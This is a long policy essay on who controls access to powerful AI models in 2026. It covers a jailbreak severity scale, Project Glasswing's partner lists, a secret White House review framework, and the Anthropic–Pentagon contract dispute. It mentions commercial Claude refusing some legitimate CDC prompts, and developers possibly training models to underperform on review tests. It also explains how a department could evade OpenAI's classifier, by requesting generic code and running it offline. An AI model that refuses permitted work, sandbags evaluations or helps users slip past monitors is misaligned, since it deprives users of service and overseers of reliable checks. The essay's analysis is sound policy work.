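By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the June bypass would start at CJS-0 because every capability it revealed was available elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale, and its own model was the one shut down. The draft leaves open who should do the scoring when a developer and a government disagree. On 26 June, CNAS proposed a rival scheme that would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. Its criteria overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them is whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also for long tasks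 that the model carries out on its own. That distinction mattered for Fable 5, whose safeguards held up better on long tasks.

In late November 2026 Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page and invited comments. Anthropic can use the draft to guide its own response, and has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. But the scale doesn't bind a government, and Lutnick's conditions for lifting the order, as Reuters reported them, did not include a severity level at which he would act again.

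Scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools suits a single company deciding what to block, but it can mislead a government. Each time a developer releases a stronger model, the same jailbreak of a rival's model gets a lower score. If every company's models became more dangerous at the same time, scores could fall across the industry while attackers' abilities grew.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, with options ranging from repairing the classifier to requiring proof of identity or cutting off public access. Two officials could agree that a jailbreak deserves a CJS-3 and still choose different responses, because the score doesn't determine how much legitimate work to sacrifice or whose access to remove.

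## Who chooses the users: Project Glasswing and the White House list

Officials can't tell from a severity score whose access to remove, but a developer or a government can decide this by drawing up a list of users. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. On 2 June it announced about 150 more. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the US government a role in choosing such partners, and by mid-July the government was reportedly approving Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists.

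### How Anthropic chose its partners

Glasswing partners use the model to search their own software for flaws before attackers find them. The main criterion for partners in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also wanted partners from industries that were scarce in its first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The new partners came from more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model.

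These criteria make sense if access has to be limited. Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations and governments run. When one of them fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer, including those who will never get access themselves. Giving access to a hospital that searched only its own systems would protect far fewer people.

Access has to be scarce because every partner is another place where an employee can turn malicious or a thief can steal an account. If each of $n$ partners has an independent chance $p$ of such a failure in a year, the chance of at least one failure is

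$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% with 50 partners, 18% with 200 and more than 99% with 5,000. One failure may not be a disaster, since the developer of a hosted model can close the account once it notices. But a list large enough to serve every defender will almost certainly include some attackers.

Anthropic doesn't think a short list is enough. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing's 200 partners would be at most one in a thousand of these. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Glasswing was therefore meant to give defenders a head start.

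Anthropic's plan for using that time was better than most. It said it would end the restriction once it had developed safeguards strong enough for general release, and it was working on them. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had such safeguards yet. Seven days later it launched Fable 5 and announced that they were ready. Anthropic may have been close to finishing on 2 June, but outsiders couldn't tell what had changed in a week.

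### What the head start was worth

Anthropic, which runs the programme, reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. These flaws remain dangerous until someone repairs them, and Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

A simple model shows how much depends on repairs. Suppose that partners know of $N$ flaws and repair half of those remaining every $h$ months. If attackers get a similar model after $\tau$ months, the number of flaws still open to them is

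$$N \cdot 2^{-\tau/h}.$$

With 10,000 flaws, a six-month head start and half the flaws repaired every three months, 2,500 would remain. If it took a year to repair half, about 7,100 would remain. The fraction remaining depends only on $\tau/h$, the ratio of the head start to the time it takes to repair half the flaws, so repairing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the head start. Anthropic's plan to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them is therefore sensible, and it also weakens the case for keeping the model from others for longer.

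Small organisations, independent researchers and people in countries without partners benefited only indirectly. They could install the partners' updates, but an update also shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release. Anthropic offered everyone else Claude Security, which at the time used weaker public models to search code and suggest repairs. Some organisations lobbied for two months for a place on the list, but the June announcement describes no way to apply for Glasswing or to appeal.

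*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's Daybreak as a similar programme. Glasswing selects organisations mainly by how many people depend on their code, while Daybreak's tiers set how much an approved user can do. OpenAI also subsidises access for public agencies and essential services. This helps organisations that Glasswing's main criterion leaves out, such as a small town's water company, which can't affect 100 million people but may badly need help.

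Anthropic has since moved from choosing partners to inviting applications through its two verification programmes. Applicants unknown to the company can now request access and see what they must prove, but Anthropic still decides whom to approve.

### An executive order about models that can hack

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told a group of agencies to design a process for reviewing and sharing powerful models within 60 days. The process has four steps:

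1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of cyber capabilities.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
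4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have a model to themselves. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Anthropic's main criterion would usually miss these organisations, so the order could have widened access as well as restricting it.

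By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so an organisation left off the list cannot sue under it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary in form, but notes that the classified tests and the review period were the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

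The government began to influence access before the agencies had finished the process. In late June, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers for two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

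### Does the White House approve releases?

CNBC reported on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could get frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's summary of the story, both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

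Both accounts could be true if developers were free to stay out of the programme but had to accept the government's choice of users once they joined. But they may not have been entirely free to stay out. The June export control order had come within hours of Anthropic declining to withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department was still threatening further controls.

De Mooy thinks developers probably comply because they expect resisting to be worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description seems fair, although the evidence that the government approves each list comes from unnamed sources. A developer could test the White House's claim by declining the review, releasing a covered model and seeing whether anything happened.

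Joint selection also makes it harder to know who is responsible for a decision. If a company applies for early access and hears nothing, it can't tell whether the developer or the government turned it down. The developer can blame the government, and the government can answer that the programme is voluntary and the model belongs to the developer.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework on 1 August, the last of the 60 days. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House announced this two days later but did not release the framework or say how it would measure models or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) reported that it had still not been released on 10 September. Conner wrote in mid-October that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who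 had access to it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework in August to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, then sent a letter asking the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy strengthened the largest developers while everyone else had to work without knowing what the framework contained.

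Some of this secrecy has a security rationale. If the NSA published its test tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and escape the review. Other governments might also learn from the tasks which attacks American officials fear most. With a list of partners, thieves would know whose accounts to steal. An agency that reviews an unreleased model may also have to protect the developer's trade secrets, and the order explicitly provides for this.

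These reasons support hiding the test questions and perhaps the names of some partners, but not what an organisation must do to qualify or how long a review can last. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that triggered those controls and kept its assessment methods classified, so a company could work out its obligations without learning how officials broke codes.

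The government could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review. For example, it could say that it reviews models able to carry out an attack from start to finish without human help, while keeping the particular test networks secret. An attacker would learn very little from this description.

### What happened by December

Who may use these models remained largely unsettled in the autumn. The government's testing centre, which had assessed Fable 5's safeguards in June, became weaker and changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, says the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its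 offices. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Critics feared that officials would soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre doesn't select trusted partners, so neither outcome would change the list directly. But its reports gave outsiders one of the few ways to check whether a model was dangerous enough to justify restricting it. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments days after Trump signed the June order.

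On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

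These milestones cover controls on model behavior, which are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of them concerns who may use a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still choose its users however it liked.

The accord might affect access indirectly. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. If vetting became normal practice in this way, a developer that sold an exploit-writing model to anyone who asked might look negligent, even though companies had set the standard themselves and no legislature had required it.

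### The case for choosing users

Toby Shevlane made an early argument for this approach in *Structured access* (2022). He proposed that developers host a model and control how each person uses it, instead of handing out a copy. He wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while preserving safe uses.

Shevlane thought structured access needed more than the developer's servers, and wrote that the wider institutions around it still needed a great deal of development. Those institutions matter because structured access gives the developer more power over users than publishing a model would. Somebody has to decide how the developer may use that power, and the technology works equally well whether a company, an official or a legislature decides.

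Proposals for differential access go further and select users in order to favour defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that developers promote wide access to less dangerous cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a small number of vetted defenders. Glasswing resembles the last of these, and Anthropic says it hopes to create "a permanent advantage for defenders".

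Early access alone seems unlikely to give defenders a permanent advantage. If other developers catch up within a year, attackers will eventually have similar models, and defenders will keep only the benefit of the repairs they made in the meantime. Choosing who gets access can still be very valuable during that year. It may also have to be repeated for each new generation of models, in which case the temporary list becomes a standing institution and needs rules suited to that role.

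### Favouritism and advantage to large firms

The Information wrote that membership of the government's trusted partner programme may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", because it lets a company use the most advanced models before the public can. If two firms sell security software and only one is a partner, the partner can use the models to find flaws in its product and perhaps to develop the next one, while its rival has to wait. Customers may also take membership as a sign that the government thinks the firm is trustworthy.

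About 100 organisations had access in early August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. De Mooy calls this "industrial policy without accountability" and argues that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

A fair process would also admit many large firms early, because a flaw in an operating system endangers more people than a flaw in a local shop's website. A list dominated by large firms therefore doesn't prove favouritism. Outsiders need to know whether officials would get the same list by applying a stated criterion. If there is no such criterion, outsiders can't check this, even if officials chose every partner honestly.

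American controls on computer chips show how discretion can go wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. A New York Times investigation later found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen companies as buyers or server assemblers. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

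That episode supports the suspicion that lobbying can influence access decisions, though it doesn't show that lobbying influenced the list of AI partners. It also shows an advantage of formal licensing. The Commerce Department had to keep records of its approvals, and in November the chair of a House committee released them. Members of Congress could see that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, and could name the companies. They would find it much harder to examine a partner list that developers and officials agreed on informally.

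Keeping the framework secret affects who can build these models as well as who can use them, because developers that have read it have an advantage. A large company that knows roughly what triggers a review can plan a launch around it, while a start-up may spend months on a model before learning that it needs a review. That uncertainty may lead the start-up's investors to put their money elsewhere.

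### What a collective decision would need

A government list is a collective decision only if people can see the rule, predict how officials will apply it and contest the result. De Mooy's standards for reviewing models also work for selecting users, and the executive order falls short of nearly all of them.

| What people would need | What Executive Order 14409 provides |
|---|---|
| A published threshold for restricting a model | A classified test and a decision by the director of the NSA |
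| Published criteria for choosing users | The general aims of secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure |
| A time limit | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model, but no limit on the partners' head start |
| Written reasons | Assessments that officials share with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| An appeal | No right that anyone can enforce in court |
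| A voice for those left out | None |

The unpublished framework may contain some of what the order lacks. An organisation that can't read the framework can't rely on it, however.

A published threshold is hard to write. Several laws and bills use the amount of computation that went into training a model, which De Mooy notes is easy to measure and known to the developer in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets it at $10^{26}$. But as training methods improve, models need less computation to reach the same capability. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that needs $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations today would need $10^{26}$ in two years, and a slightly later version with the same dangerous abilities would fall below the proposed American threshold. Further training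 can also make a model more capable while adding little computation. De Mooy therefore recommends using computation only to decide which models to examine, and then testing what they can do.

On time limits, she proposes that a developer may release its model when the review period ends unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Without this rule, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. However, the government may have no suitable power. In June it used export law, though many lawyers doubted that this covered a hosted model. If Congress adopted the time limit without creating a power to stop a dangerous release, officials would have to choose between allowing the release and relying on another law that may not apply.

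The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. But they do depend on the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of, so they are less independent of the agency whose judgement they would check than of the developers.

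The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rule might admit any company that runs a power grid and meets certain security standards. The company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could point to the criterion it had met. This would be a large improvement and would weaken security only slightly.

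The debate over appeals has mostly overlooked the organizations that officials leave off the list. De Mooy proposes an appeal for developers who disagree with the government's decision about their model, but a developer with an approved model and a list of paying partners may have no reason to complain. A hospital or laboratory left off the list needs an appeal, and someone other than the people who chose the list should hear it.

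Organisations left out also need a say before officials write the criteria, because an appeal only tests whether officials followed the criteria. A public comment period would let small utilities explain that a criterion based on the number of people affected will always exclude them. Foreign organisations have a more basic problem. A Canadian utility's customers can't vote for Congress, even though the utility might depend on an American model as much as an American utility does.

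### What existing laws cover

Most AI legislation sets out what developers must do to make their models safe, but not who may use them. New York's RAISE Act is typical. It requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A developer could meet these requirements whether it sold its best model to everyone or only to a few chosen customers.

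New York has also set up a public testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists from the state. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, so for now it can't check a decision to restrict an unreleased model. California's 2025 law on frontier models, like the RAISE Act, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

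Proposals in Congress are similar. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report on changes to the FRONTIER Act that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would add transparency rules, independent audits and security tests. These measures could give the public better evidence about which models are dangerous, but none of the provisions in these accounts covers who should get access to a dangerous one.

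The closest American examples of access rules concern chips. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and would also ban remote access to them. If Congress passed it, the restriction would largely qualify as a collective decision about access. But it would cover the hardware for building and running models, and would not determine which American hospitals or foreign allies may use a finished model.

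Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Lau and colleagues describe Democrats' plans to investigate chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and government surveillance. Lawmakers have also mentioned ties between the White House and industry, so they may well ask how officials chose the trusted partners. An investigation could reveal the criteria, but Congress would have to pass a law to make the government follow them.

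The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities more power over developers. The developer of a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest that classification. If the risk is serious enough, the European Commission can ask the developer to restrict the model's sale or withdraw it. These rules set the conditions for offering a model in Europe but don't determine which Europeans may use it.

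European law also can't guarantee that Europeans get a model at all. The Commission can penalise an American company for selling an unsafe product in Europe, but the company can respond by not selling there. If the US government tells a developer which foreign organisations may have a model, a European hospital has no legal claim against either of them. A European government that wanted access would have to negotiate with the company and the US government, so it matters whether the American framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

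The AI Act contains one detailed rule about who may use a dangerous capability. Police may use real-time facial recognition to identify people in public places only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and only if national law allows it. They normally need permission beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data.

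This rule has published criteria, a deadline and a decision maker outside the police. It was easier to write than a rule for models that can hack would be, because the users are a small group of public officials and the purposes are few. A legislature couldn't list the hundreds of thousands of organisations that may need a model like Mythos, but it could set the criteria and deadlines in a statute, let an agency or an accredited firm vet the applicants, and give rejected applicants a hearing before an independent body.

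## The Pentagon contracts: safeguards in place of agreed limits on use

The European rule on facial recognition limits what the state may do with a dangerous capability. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to keep similar limits on the US Defense Department by contract, and the department rejected them. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the department and claimed that its technical safeguards would enforce much the same limits better than Anthropic's contract had.

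The dispute was over what the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could do with the models. Nobody doubted who the user was or whether it should have access.

### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025. The terms of use, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concern about these terms at the time, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

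Anthropic couldn't enforce the usage policy by technical means. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. Unless the model's training happened to make it refuse a task, the limits depended on the department keeping its word.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

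Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life, across the whole population. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He had offered to work with the department to improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

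Better engineering could eventually resolve much of the objection to autonomous weapons, but not the objection to mass surveillance, because a more capable model would make such surveillance easier.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

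### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic held to its position, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, was still negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

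Because each law has its own route to court, Anthropic had to sue twice, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the department |
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that any person will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
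| Anthropic's open insistence on limits | Not sabotage | Enough to count as a risk, whatever the motive |
| Why Hegseth acted | To punish public criticism | Because contract talks had failed |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional, since nothing made the matter urgent | Acceptable, given the urgency and the war with Iran that began within days |

According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned in the Washington ruling that Anthropic deliberately manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", but found that the law did not require a bad motive. On this reading, training a model to refuse tasks can itself make its supplier a security risk.

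The appeals court's majority feared that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). General Lemnitzer had the same fear about locks on nuclear weapons. But the evidence for this fear was thin in Anthropic's case. The district court found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the department had it, and that the department tested each new model before use. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, so the appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and future updates.

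A trained refusal that testing missed could still appear in the middle of an operation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody suggested that the refusals were malicious, and Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but even a short delay could matter during an outbreak or a battle.

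On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026) expects this one to, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

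Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings.

### What OpenAI agreed to

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's order, before the two sides had signed a formal contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three purposes for which the department may not use the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

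The published contract language doesn't support Tom's Hardware's description of OpenAI's conditions as functionally identical to the ones Anthropic had insisted on. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where they were legal. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and then mostly restates existing law and policy. For example, it bars the model from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

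The surveillance terms were similar at first, ruling out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information in line with a list of existing laws and directives. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a stronger clause, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's main example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

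This was a real improvement, and it came from contract language, although OpenAI presents its technical safeguards as the main advantage of its approach. The word "intentionally" still leaves a gap. Anthropic had warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user meant it to, and the new clause doesn't clearly cover such accidents.

OpenAI was also asked what would happen if the government changed the law or its own policies. It replied that the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published language gives a date for only one of these rules, the department's directive on autonomous weapons, dated 25 January 2023. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable" laws and directives, which could mean whichever are in force at the time. Unpublished clauses may confirm OpenAI's interpretation.

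### Would the safeguards enforce the limits?

OpenAI gives three reasons for confidence: its models run only in the cloud, it runs its own classifiers, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. It contrasts this with other AI labs that "relied primarily on usage policies". That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement, because a supplier that can't see any prompts is unlikely to discover that a customer has broken the contract.

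**Running only in the cloud.** OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself, and OpenAI doesn't supply models for such devices. This should prevent the department from putting OpenAI's model in a drone that has to work without a connection, but a model on a distant server could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a communications link. OpenAI would see the same request whether a person approved each target or other software passed it on automatically, so the safeguard is much better at controlling where the model runs than how the military uses its answers.

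Running a model in the cloud is no obstacle to surveillance, because anyone analysing the records of millions of people would want to do it in a data centre.

A classifier may lack the facts it needs to judge whether a request is acceptable. Suppose an analyst asks the model to list where a certain phone was each night in March. The phone might belong to a foreign spy or to an American who attended a protest. The request might not reveal the owner's nationality, how the government got the data or whether a judge approved the search. The department could connect the classifier to records containing some of these facts, but the department would then be supplying the evidence used to judge its own conduct.

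Mass surveillance should be easier to detect than a single dangerous question about biology because it involves many requests. Let $d$ be the share of requests that a classifier flags in a forbidden surveillance programme, and $f$ the share it flags in lawful intelligence work. After $n$ requests, the classifier will flag about $nd$ in the forbidden programme and $nf$ in a lawful one of the same size. If $n$ is 100,000, $d$ is 0.02% and $f$ is 0.01%, the forbidden programme will produce about 20 flags and the lawful one about 10, a difference that might be enough to prompt an investigation. But if the requests in both programmes look alike, $d$ equals $f$, and counting flags can't distinguish the programmes however large $n$ is.

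The department could also use the model without giving it any personal data. An engineer might ask for a program that matches location records with names, then run the program on the department's own computers. The classifier would receive only an ordinary coding request. The contract could forbid this use of the program, but OpenAI would have no technical way to detect it.

OpenAI says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. It can therefore add a classifier without asking the department if it discovers a new kind of abuse, but it can also loosen or remove one on its own, whereas changing the contract requires both parties to agree. OpenAI could come under pressure to loosen its safeguards, since the designation of Anthropic showed what a company may lose by resisting the department. OpenAI has said that it won't weaken them to improve performance on national security work,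 but outsiders can't check this on a classified network.

OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers might notice a breach that a classifier missed, especially if they help to build the system. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the department's work they can see or whom they should tell. Secrecy rules would normally keep them from telling the public. They could report a breach within the company, and OpenAI says it would then have the right to end the contract. Any Americans under surveillance would probably never find out, and they aren't parties to the contract.

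Amodei was harsher in a memo to staff that later leaked, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the messaging about the deal "straight up lies", as the district court recounts. Anthropic apologised for the memo, which he had written within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's posts. "Theater" is too strong a word, because the safeguards should keep OpenAI's models out of disconnected weapons and could expose a careless or blatant breach. But the safeguards OpenAI describes are not enough to justify its statement that it was "confident" its models could not end up powering autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

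Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations, but Anthropic could not have stopped Claude Gov from answering a request, while a classifier that OpenAI runs in the cloud might be able to block one. The published terms allow the department all lawful uses and give OpenAI full discretion over its safeguards, but they do not cover cases where a safeguard blocks a lawful use. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, updating a classifier to block requests might count too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises a similar worry about cloud providers that threaten to cut off a customer who hasn't paid. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and it has good reason to hope that the full court agrees, because the ruling could also apply to its own classifiers.

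### Who should decide what the military may do?

The department argues that an elected government, not a company, should decide how to defend the country, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, soldiers would have to work with a patchwork of rules that nobody had voted for, and might find out in the middle of a battle that a tool was forbidden. As an example, Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The department's position is that no commander under attack could rely on such an arrangement.

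Amodei accepted part of this. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for a certain use is different from making military decisions, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The district court agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers, but ruled against the department because it had then punished Anthropic.

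Michael has also made Anthropic's limits sound broader than they were. In November he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record shows that by the end of the talks Anthropic was refusing only two uses, and RedState reports that the company allowed weapons development.

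The argument from democracy is strongest where elected lawmakers have made a decision. Congress has not settled whether the government may use AI to combine purchased records on millions of Americans. Amodei notes that members of both parties have opposed buying such records, but the purchases remain legal. A contract for "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the choice to the officials who want to use the model. Someone who believes that elected representatives should decide has equally good reasons to reject Anthropic's veto and to want Congress to pass a law.

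A classifier, a contract and a law would each settle a different part of the matter:

| | What it can settle | Who can change it | Who can respond to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Whether the model answers a particular request | OpenAI | OpenAI, if the classifier or its staff notice |
| A contract term | What the department may do with one company's models | The company and the department together | The company, mainly by ending the contract |
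| A statute | What the department may do with any model or other software | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Courts and Congress, if someone brings the breach to light |

A classifier might block a clumsy request to analyse the purchased records. OpenAI's amended contract forbids the department to use OpenAI's models for deliberate domestic surveillance with such data, however cleverly an analyst words the request. But the department could still do the work with another company's model if that company had accepted "any lawful use" without further conditions. Only a statute could rule that out. A statute would be hard to enforce without monitoring, because people can't challenge secret surveillance that they don't know about. Congress might therefore want to require the kind of logs and technical checks that OpenAI describes and give an independent inspector access to them.

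Common procurement terms would be a smaller step. OpenAI asked the department to offer every AI lab the same terms, which would at least stop it from choosing the supplier with the fewest limits. Hegseth's January memorandum already standardised contracts towards fewer limits, which did not require a vote in Congress. The department also planned a working group on privacy and national security. OpenAI's announcement lists the group's members as leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and the department, and does not mention Congress or anyone representing the people whose records the models might analyse.

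## Open-weight models, where the developer controls neither safeguards nor access

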